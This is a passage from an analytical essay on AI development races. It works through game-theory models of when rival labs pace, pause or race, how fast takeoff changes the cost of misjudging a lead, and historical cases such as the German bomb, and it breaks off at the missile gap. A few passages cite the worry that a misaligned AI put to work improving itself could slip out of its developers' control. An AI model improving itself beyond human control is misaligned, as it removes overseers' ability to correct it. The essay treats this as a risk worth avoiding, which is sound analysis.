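A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival's does. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β a year. If both move along the threshold at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they face no risk but their profits grow at only g(α − β). With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard above the threshold, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth:

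- Pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Racing together: 1 / (r + hazard − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by pacing. If α − β = 0.1 and g = 0.5, racing gives 10% growth a year and pacing gives 5%, so both firms gain from pacing once the hazard exceeds 5% a year.

This is also the lowest hazard at which pacing can be an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither firm could improve by changing its own. The hazard at which racing stops being an equilibrium is higher, at (1 − g)α. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth from its own progress, but its rival's progress still eats into its profit. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, there are three regions:

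- Below 5% a year, the firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible.
- Between 5% and 15%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 15%, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 2% and 6% at g = 0.8, because the firms then give up less growth by pacing. Faster profit growth raises the cutoffs. If racing together doubled profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69, and at g = 0.5 the hazard would have to reach 35% a year before the firms gained from pacing. That figure is alarming, but it applies to firms that care only about their own profits.

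### The leader's stopping rule

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind always races to catch up. The leader races until it is a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader moves along the threshold at speed g until its rival catches up, and then they continue together. The chosen distance can be zero, but if the hazard starts near zero and rises gradually, the leader may do better by racing a little past the threshold before it pauses.

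A leader can also wait too long to pause. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year anywhere above the threshold and the discount rate is 15%. Two level firms would then wait up to 3.2 years for safety research to catch up, which is how long it needs if they are 1.6 years of full-speed development ahead of it. If they are further ahead, they race, because a longer wait would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger. A leader that plans to pause later therefore has a reason not to let its systems get too far ahead of safety research.

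In the middle region, the leader's choice depends on what its rival will do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader on the threshold slows down until its small lead is gone. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and it ends up 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed down. If the rival starts pacing instead, slowing down is worth about 7% more than racing, according to their formulas.

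Their firms know which of these will happen. A real leader would have to guess, but it could use the same formulas to work out how confident it needs to be. The next table gives the lowest chance of the rival joining in at which the leader should slow down until the rival catches up. It assumes a leader on the threshold and uses the earlier figures (α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%).

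| Hazard above the threshold | Lead of 6 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year or less | Never slow down | Never slow down | Never slow down |
| 7% | 44% | 98% | Never slow down |
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 61% |
| 12% | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| 15% or more | Always slow down | Always slow down | Always slow down |

At a hazard of 10%, a leader with a six-month lead can reasonably slow down even if it thinks its rival will probably go on racing. It gives up a fairly small advantage, avoids the danger for a year while the rival catches up, and can then race again. Above 15%, it gains from the safe period whatever the rival does afterwards.

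In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. In the worked example, a wide lead made pausing safe because the leader only has to finish first and can give up any months it doesn't need. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish, every month of lead earns money, and the slowdown lasts until the whole lead is gone. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the contest is closer to the worked example, while a company selling AI in a growing market is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model.

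### Progress that rivals can't see

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a deployment lag, in which a firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time before releasing it. The model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is released.

Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and each will race forever if it catches the other racing. With a six-month lag and g = 0.5, a firm that secretly races is three months ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can race from then on but can't win those three months back. Beyond a certain lag, cheating pays and pacing breaks down. With the same figures as before, their formula gives these limits:

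| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 10% | 5.8 years |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months therefore prevents pacing only when the firms had little to gain from it. But these figures assume fairly slow growth. If the growth rates, the hazard and the discount rate were all ten times higher, each limit would be a tenth as long, and the first would be less than three weeks. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

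Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through evaluators such as METR working inside the company. Amodei has offered outside evaluators that kind of access. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disclosure helps because a firm that sees its rival break away can respond, which discourages the rival from trying. In Armstrong's one-shot race, by contrast, revealing capabilities often increased the danger because close rivals cut corners.

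### When stopping is permanent

In the *Racing to Ruin* model, a firm that stops can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that rebuilding teams and infrastructure might cost so much that stopping is permanent in practice. Two firms that are level with each other advance at the same speed until they stop. The danger ends once both have stopped, but it continues if only one stops.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop when the hazard reaches α. A firm whose rival has stopped at the same level gains from continuing as long as the growth in its profit exceeds the hazard, and with the same profit formula as before, that growth is α. Once the hazard reaches α, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

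Suppose again that α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and that the hazard starts at 2% a year and doubles every year. The firms stop after 3.9 years, when the hazard reaches 30%. Both would do better to stop after 2.3 years, when it reaches 10%, because after that the growth from advancing together (α − β) no longer makes up for the hazard. But if one stopped then, the other would continue alone for 30% growth. The chance of disaster before they stop is therefore 33% instead of 11%, even though both firms are rational and nothing is hidden.

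Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random lag. The firm that stops first loses ground until the other notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the lag is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and both firms may race until disaster strikes. But the lag has to be very long. In the paper's numerical example, its average must be more than 15 times the average time to disaster while a firm is racing.

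With shorter lags, the firms stop eventually, but each wants to stop second. The first to stop loses some profit to the other, so both continue past the point where they would have stopped with instant detection. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average lag. Waiting longer to gain a small advantage would be irrational because both firms lose value while they wait.

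In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger remains after everyone has stopped, a firm should stop when its profit growth falls below a threshold, which is the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. For example, a firm might have 15% growth, a 15% discount rate and a hazard that rises by five percentage points a year. If the hazard is now 10%, the threshold is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20, so the firm should stop. If it is already 30%, the threshold is only 0.05/0.45 ≈ 0.11, so the firm should continue. A firm in great danger expects to lose its future profits anyway, so it has less reason to avoid adding to the danger. This gives a leader that cares only about profit another reason to stop early or not at all, and it gives everyone else a reason not to leave the decision to such a leader.

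### Why faster detection can hurt before it helps

A firm might also worry that its rival will never stop, even when stopping would be in the rival's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm a probability that its rival is rational, which the July version calls trust. There are three zones:

- With low trust, both firms always race until disaster strikes.
- With medium trust, rational firms may stop together at an agreed time, but they may also race forever.
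- With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first, so two rational firms are less likely to race forever. The more they trust each other, the smaller that chance must be.

The boundaries between the zones depend on the detection lag. The next table uses the paper's formulas and numerical example to compare four plans for a firm that sees an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational. Values are in multiples of the firm's current profit per unit of time. A lag of 1 equals the average time until disaster while someone is racing.

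| Average detection lag | Stop at the agreed time | Wait for proof that the rival stopped then | Stop first while the rival waits for proof | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

At a lag of 4, waiting for proof that the other firm has stopped takes so long that disaster will probably come first. A firm therefore does better to stop at the agreed time, as long as it expects a rational rival to do the same. At a lag of 1, proof comes sooner, so each firm would rather continue until it sees that the other has stopped. But if both wait, neither stops. Neither gains by stopping first yet, because 1.07 is less than 1.18, so both race until disaster.

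At a lag of 0.25, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to notice and follow quickly. This raises the value of stopping first to 1.31, which is better than racing forever. Each firm may still wait for the other to stop first, but the chance that two rational firms never stop is now at most 56%.

A leader probably shouldn't oppose better monitoring because of this. In the example, faster detection does harm only if the firm puts the chance of a rational rival between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed stop breaks down. The harmful lags are also long, running from about 3 to 12 years for the firm in the table if racing led to disaster after five years on average.

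Labs could still be tempted to wait for proof in a real agreement. Lawfare reports that Anthropic wants a pause to include several leading labs in more than one country, and wants each lab to be able to verify that the others have stopped. If every lab insisted on that proof before stopping, none would stop. They would have to stop on an agreed date and check afterwards, or one would have to go first. The article adds that antitrust law might forbid such an agreement between companies.

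### When a laggard gambles

In the models so far, recklessness is a matter of speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues ask when a state would use a technology before it understands how to make it safe. Two states learn about the technology over time, at partly random rates. In every period, each can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a less powerful version that it understands better. Using the technology may win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. There are three levels of knowledge, and at the highest the technology is safe and always works.

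A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e. When the leader is about to win, the laggard might still win and avoid losing e by using its technology now, but it might also cause a disaster and lose a further 1 − e. If w is the chance that the attempt ends the race, in victory or disaster, and d is the chance that it ends in disaster, the attempt is worthwhile for the laggard when e × (w − d) > (1 − e) × d, which simplifies to e × w > d.

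With a 20% risk of disaster and technology that would end the race half the time, the laggard gambles if enmity, e, is above 0.4. If its technology would end the race only a quarter of the time, e has to be above 0.8. In the full model, the laggard might also catch up by waiting, which changes the exact threshold, but it still gambles only if enmity is high and its technology is fairly effective.

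The effect of a gap between the two states therefore depends on their enmity. When enmity is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. When enmity is moderate, a close race is more dangerous than a gap, because both states start using the technology once the laggard catches up. When enmity is high, catching up makes a capable laggard more careful, because it can then compete using a version of the technology that it understands better.

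In older economic models of research races, by contrast, firms are most willing to increase their research when the race is close, according to the review in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016). Effort and recklessness may peak at different distances between rivals, so a leader that sees its rival spending less shouldn't assume that the rival has become safer.

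A leader facing a bitter, capable laggard may also use a riskier version to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Pausing would give the laggard more time to gamble, although it would also let it learn to be safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against applying this too generally, and think it may be better to reduce enmity, which never increases the risk in their model.

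They also find that a small improvement in safety can raise the total risk of disaster. In one example with e = 0.3, if using the most powerful version a state can build carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, neither state uses it while one is behind. If that risk is below about 17%, both use it at every stage, and the total risk jumps. A leader that shared a partial safety fix could therefore encourage its rival to deploy something it had been afraid to use. This is an exception to Emery-Xu and colleagues' advice to share safety knowledge, though a fix that removed most of the danger would still help.

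### If the leader doesn't know its position

None of these models has a leader that is unsure of its lead in the way that real AI companies are. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see each other's capability at once or after a fixed lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms start level and are unsure only whether the rival has stopped and whether it is rational. Stafford and colleagues let both states see each other's knowledge in every period. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) comes closer to real secrecy, because its players can't see what their rivals have found or done, but it is about ordinary research and market entry, with examples such as self-driving cars.

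With a fixed lag, a leader can be unsure of its lead, but only within known limits. Suppose every company releases its models exactly three months after building them. A leader whose internal model is five months ahead of its rival's latest release knows its true lead is between two and five months, so it could plan for the worst case of two months. Real companies don't keep to a fixed lag and may never release some models, so a leader can't be sure how old its information about a rival is.

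Even so, the leader may not need a precise estimate of its lead. In the table for the leader's stopping rule, at a hazard of 10%, slowing down requires an 11% chance that the rival joins in if the lead is six months, and a 25% chance if it is one year. A leader that puts that chance at 30% should slow down in either case. At a hazard of 7%, the same leader should race in either case, so it might learn more from studying its own systems than from measuring its lead more exactly. It would still need to be fairly sure that it was ahead, because slowing down while behind wouldn't reduce the danger from the most capable system.

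## How fast takeoff changes the cost of misjudging a lead

A leader that believes it is six months ahead may be only three months ahead. How much this mistake matters depends on how far AI systems improve in three months. If ability doubles every T months on both sides, the leader overestimates the ratio of its ability to its rival's by a factor of 2^(3/T).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that the agent is expected to complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder new tasks. The next table compares a leader whose horizon is 27 hours with a rival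 three months behind.

| Doubling time (T) | Improvement in three months | Rival's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's 2025 estimate for the years since 2019) | 1.35 times | 20 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 1 month (an invented figure for a fast takeoff) | 8 times | 3.4 hours |

In the last row, the leader's agents handle three days' work about as reliably as the rival's handle an afternoon's.

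METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and it never changed by more than 10%. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally reliable, horizons grow by a factor of between 1.7 and 1.9 in three months. The horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than three months of progress, but the error would affect the leader and its rival alike, so most of it cancels out when they are compared.

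The meaning of "1.8 times" is less clear. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each step is an equal increase. Time horizons have this problem too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises more regularly with task length, so equal multiples may be a fairer measure of improvement at today's longer horizons.

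Benchmarks may also exaggerate what either side can do with its models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted. If that continues, a three-month error makes less difference to actual research than the table suggests.

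### A measure that has sped up more

Developers also track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first large stage of training. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He accepted that they would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzes these figures for METR. They cover 13 models, all tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. By this measure, three months now bring as much progress as 21 months did at the old pace.

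The new pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. In that case, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has worked through that backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

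Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. The omission can be large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. METR found that two broader capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer outputs.

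A company can use loss to track its own pretraining, but not to measure its lead over other companies. Models split text into units differently and learn from different data, so a lower loss at one company doesn't prove that it is ahead.

### When progress feeds on itself

A constant doubling time is a doubtful assumption once AI does much of the research that produces better AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable AI. The total effort also depends on computing power for experiments, so doubling the research work may not double the total effort.

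Suppose the first doubling of AI ability takes four months, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the one before because the easy improvements come first. If each doubling of ability also doubles the total effort applied each month, each doubling takes three quarters (1.5/2) as long as the last. The doublings take 4 months, 3 months, 2.25 months and so on. Even an endless series of them would take only 16 months, though some physical limit would end the process before then.

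If the same improvement in AI raises total effort only 1.3 times, because experiments have to wait for chips, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. The next table shows the ratio of the leader's ability to its rival's in each case, assuming the rival follows the same path three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Each doubling of ability raises effort 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
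|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 28 |

The lead is three months in every cell, so early on the leader couldn't tell from the size of its lead which column it was in.

Davidson works at Forethought, a research organization that has studied the last column in some detail. Forethought calls the process a software intelligence explosion when better algorithms and data drive it without any increase in computing power. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A three-month lead would equal at least nine months of progress at the ordinary pace in the first case, and at least two and a half years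 in the second.

The best evidence on whether the loop has started comes from METR's study of Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. They all now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, companies will probably have an AI in 2027 that could replace their human researchers. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave that only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a simple extrapolation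 reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

A single doubling in the speed of AI progress doesn't show that the speed will keep doubling. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, argues that OpenAI had a similar doubling in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a steady rate. Anthropic's speedup could therefore have come from the same large-scale reinforcement learning a year later, without a feedback loop. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found an acceleration on three of four metrics, but mainly in programming and mathematics. Those fields suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically.

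Both explanations fit the public data. METR also saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### How many months the rivals trail

Published estimates of the lead mostly compare the best proprietary models, which are American, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, makes a similar comparison on Epoch AI's index of hacking and other cybersecurity skills. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate by Mozilla in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The last two columns convert each lag into a capability gap.

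| Model | Estimated lag | Gap at T = 3.6 | Gap at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese (Raschka) | 93 days | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| Chinese open-weight models (Mozilla) | About 4 months | 2.2 times | 16 times |
| Amazon Ergo, American (Raschka) | 177 days | 3.1 times | 56 times |
| GLM-5.3, Chinese, cybersecurity only (Barry) | 6–7 months | 3.2–3.8 times | 64–128 times |

The conversions are rough because METR's doubling time is based largely on software tasks, and cybersecurity skills may improve at a different rate. The last column shows what the same lags would mean in a fast takeoff.

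The estimates for Chinese models range from three to seven months, so a leader that picked one at random could easily be wrong by the three months in the formula. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. An old test that two models both pass will show no gap between them.

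All these estimates leave out unreleased models. They also say little about the race between American companies, whose models are mostly proprietary.

Lag estimates measure past progress. A lag of 93 days means that the rival is now where the frontier was 93 days ago, but the leader wants to know how long the rival will need to reach today's frontier. The two are equal only if the rival now moves as fast as the leader did over those 93 days. If the leader had doubled its speed by then and the rival still hasn't, the rival will need about six months. If the rival is copying the leader's methods or distilling its models, it may need less than three.

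### Why a false lead costs more

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. He argues that this depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts years, several projects could go through it at the same time. If it lasts months, either outcome is possible.

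Suppose a leader thinks it is six months ahead and expects takeoff to last two months. It could pause for four months and still finish just as its rival begins, so a fast takeoff can make a pause quite safe if the leader is right about its lead. But if its true lead is three months, it will start takeoff a month after its rival, and the rival will finish while the leader is only halfway through. In a takeoff lasting two years, the same mistake would put the leader one month behind, with 23 months left to catch up before the rival finishes.

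Luck may still play a part in a faster takeoff, but it matters less. If we measure performance in doublings of ability and set decisiveness (m) at 1 in Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula, a three-month lead gives a 61% chance of winning when ability doubles every 7 months (T = 7), 70% when it doubles every 3.6 months and 95% when it doubles every month. A developer that believes it is ahead but is actually three months behind has a 39%, 30% or 5% chance, respectively.

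A faster takeoff also leaves less time to correct the mistake. If a leader learns of its rival's progress two months late (the detection lag) and needs another month to bring its own research back to full speed, the rival can advance for three months before the leader fully responds. In that time the rival's systems become 1.8 times as able at today's pace, or 8 times as able at T = 1. A six-week pause before reassessing the rival, which sounds cautious now, would at T = 1 give the rival's systems time to become 2.6 times as able.

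Companies may also accelerate at different times, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did. If a rival secretly doubles its speed while the leader's speed stays the same, a three-month lead disappears in three months. If the leader also takes three months to detect the change, it learns of the speedup only when the rival has caught up. The leader could not have seen this coming from past lags between released models.

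### Why racing becomes more dangerous too

The effects described so far make losing worse or more likely, so they support racing as a precaution. In the worked example, the leader should pause only if its confidence in its lead exceeds a threshold (q*) of 73%. If a fast takeoff made a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold would rise to 83%.

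But a developer racing through a fast takeoff has less time to understand each system before building the next. If its testers spend four weeks on a model, its newest systems will be 1.2 times as able as that model by the end if T = 3.6, and 1.9 times as able if T = 1. Suppose this lack of time doubles the risk of disaster from racing to 40% for both developers, while a successful pause still lowers the leader's risk to 5%. At e = 0.5, racing is now worth 0.60, and pausing is worth 0.95 with a wide lead or 0.30 with a narrow one. The threshold falls to 0.30/0.65, or 46%.

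| Enmity (e) | q* if racing carries a 20% risk | q* if racing carries a 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 46% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 61% |

With both changes, the threshold is 61%, down from 73% in the original example. On these figures, a fast takeoff is on balance a reason to pause. The danger wouldn't have to double for this to hold, because at e = 0.9 any racing risk above about 29% brings the threshold below 73%.

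Fear of the rival can raise the threshold q* only so far. If racing carries a 40% risk, q* is 63% even at e = 1.

### Which effect is larger

Those figures assume that the pause reduces risk as much as before, and a fast takeoff might change that. If the pause lowers the risk only from 40% to 20%, q* at e = 0.9 is 73%, the same as its original value. If the pause lowers the risk only to 30%, q* rises to 84%, because the leader would be giving up its position for a system that is still very dangerous.

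A month of pause could achieve more in a fast takeoff if AI does much of the safety research, but less if the leader doesn't trust AI with that work or if people need a fixed number of months to check the results. Kokotajlo thinks a pause of a few months is far too short. Someone who agrees, but expects to get only a short pause, has an argument for racing, although Kokotajlo draws the opposite conclusion.

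Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow down if an AI that can replace researchers is coming in 2027. They say companies aren't on track to align such a system, and that everyone would be in an extremely bad position if a misaligned one were put to work improving itself. They would like the whole industry to pause and an international agreement to follow. They also think that if an American company built such a system soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. That weakens the case for racing, because a lead that a rival can steal isn't worth a large risk of disaster.

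People who want to race focus on what a fast takeoff would give the winner. Bessent's remark about China pulling ahead implies a very high e. Aschenbrenner would use part of a long lead to work on safety, so his position is compatible with a pause if the lead is wide enough. The two camps could agree that takeoff will be fast and still disagree about how much the danger grows, how much a pause would reduce it and whether the winner could keep its advantage.

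No experiment has measured any of these for a superintelligent system, but the danger probably grows with the prize. A system that improves too quickly for rivals to respond would also give its own developers little time to respond, as Katzke and Futerman argue. A leader that raises its e because it expects a fast takeoff should therefore also raise its estimate of the racing risk. It can't assume that a system powerful enough to serve as an overwhelming weapon would be as easy to control as today's models.

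A fast takeoff can also make the leader less sure of its lead. Suppose the leader needs a lead of at least three months to pause, and it estimates its lead at six months with a standard deviation of three. It is then 84% sure that its lead is long enough. If secret accelerations by rivals raise the standard deviation to six months, it is only 69% sure. That is enough to justify pausing if the threshold is 61%, but not if it is 73%. Better information about rivals is therefore more valuable in a fast takeoff, though it goes out of date sooner.

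### If compute or experiments limit the pace

Some people expect research to run short of computing power before progress can accelerate very far. AI can propose a thousand experiments overnight, but a company still needs chips to run them. On the strictest version of this view, extra research labor achieves almost nothing unless computing power grows too. Davidson thinks recent events rule that version out, because AI research has roughly doubled in speed even though the growth of computing power hasn't accelerated. He still finds it plausible that chips will become the bottleneck later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, which would slow progress further if computing power stayed fixed. He considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is.

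Poor judgment could be another bottleneck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A researcher who can't tell which experiments are worth running will run many that aren't, which would matter more if chips were scarce.

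These objections make an explosive takeoff less likely, but they don't imply that progress would stay at its old pace. Even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, Davidson expects it to become two to three times as fast once AI automates AI research. If ability would otherwise double every seven months, it would then double every 2.3 to 3.5 months, and misjudging a lead by three months would mean misjudging relative ability by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4. Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months would raise that factor to about 3 to 6, though this probably counts some of AI's help twice.

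In a slow takeoff, a leader that pauses by mistake can often recover by going back to full speed when it sees the rival pass, and perhaps by copying what the rival has released. Suppose that in the original example, with e = 0.5 and a 20% risk from racing, a leader that pauses with a narrow lead has a 50% chance of regaining first place. Pausing with a narrow lead is then worth 0.60 on average, up from 0.40, and q* falls from 73% to 57%.

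Slow progress also gives developers time to learn from small accidents, which could make racing safer. If the risk from racing fell to 10% for both developers while a pause still lowered the leader's risk to 5%, q* would rise to 82%, even with the same chance of recovery. The leader would lose less by pausing wrongly, but pausing would also remove less risk.

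## How past governments misjudged their rivals in weapons races

Historians can now compare what American officials believed about enemy weapons programs in the 1940s and 1950s with what the enemy was doing. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the bomb one of the most famous and well-studied examples of a transformative technology, and suggests that people working on AI could learn from its history. In three well-documented cases the United States was ahead, but in two it feared it was behind, and in the third it overestimated its lead by years.

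### The German bomb

In January 1939, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms can split. According to the Nuclear Museum, several European physicists, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, were extremely worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb. HistoryNet reports that the Germans started uranium research two years before the Americans and quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after the Allies damaged it. According to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for heavy water was to cause a chain reaction in uranium.

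The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first, but by late 1942 the Germans had concluded that an attempt to build one would probably fail. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that they continued their research but never turned it into an industrial program. In The Velvet Rocket's *The Nazi Nuclear Program* (2009), the historian Mark Walker says that Germany had the scientists and the resources, but its leaders did not really try. They spent heavily on rockets and jet aircraft instead.

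The Allies didn't know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944, nearly two years after the Germans had made their decision, the team's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg that convinced him Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he later pointed out that this was eight months before the first American test.

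The Manhattan Project went on regardless. The historian Alex Wellerstein says that its goal had gradually shifted from deterring Germany to striking first, and its target from Germany to Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic bomb test.

By then, the physicists had been worrying for three years that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They had calculated that this was very unlikely. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Edward Teller privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests, and that he and others remained worried until the test was over. The evening before the test, Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. The war with Japan was still a reason to hurry, but fear of a German bomb could no longer justify even a small risk of igniting the atmosphere.

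In 1942, the Allies behaved like a leader using maximin. Preston (2017), a student thesis at Columbia University, attributes their effort to uncertainty and fear of the worst case. But the expected-value rule would probably have led to the same choice. Suppose racing had carried a 1% risk of disaster that a pause would have removed. A leader that considered a German victory as bad as disaster would then have needed to be 99% sure of its lead before pausing, and the Allies had only hints about whether they were ahead.

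The mistake was expensive, since spending on the project reached 0.4% of US GDP by 1944. It also gave the world nuclear weapons sooner than it would otherwise have had them. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done "nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues have him writing this to President Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.)

Proof of the German decision might have had more effect in early 1943, when the Allies still had most of the work to do. By late 1944 they had nearly finished the bomb and had another enemy, Japan, to use it on. A leader that races as a precaution could guard against this by deciding at the start what evidence about its rival would make it slow down.

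### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. In November, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they hurried. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

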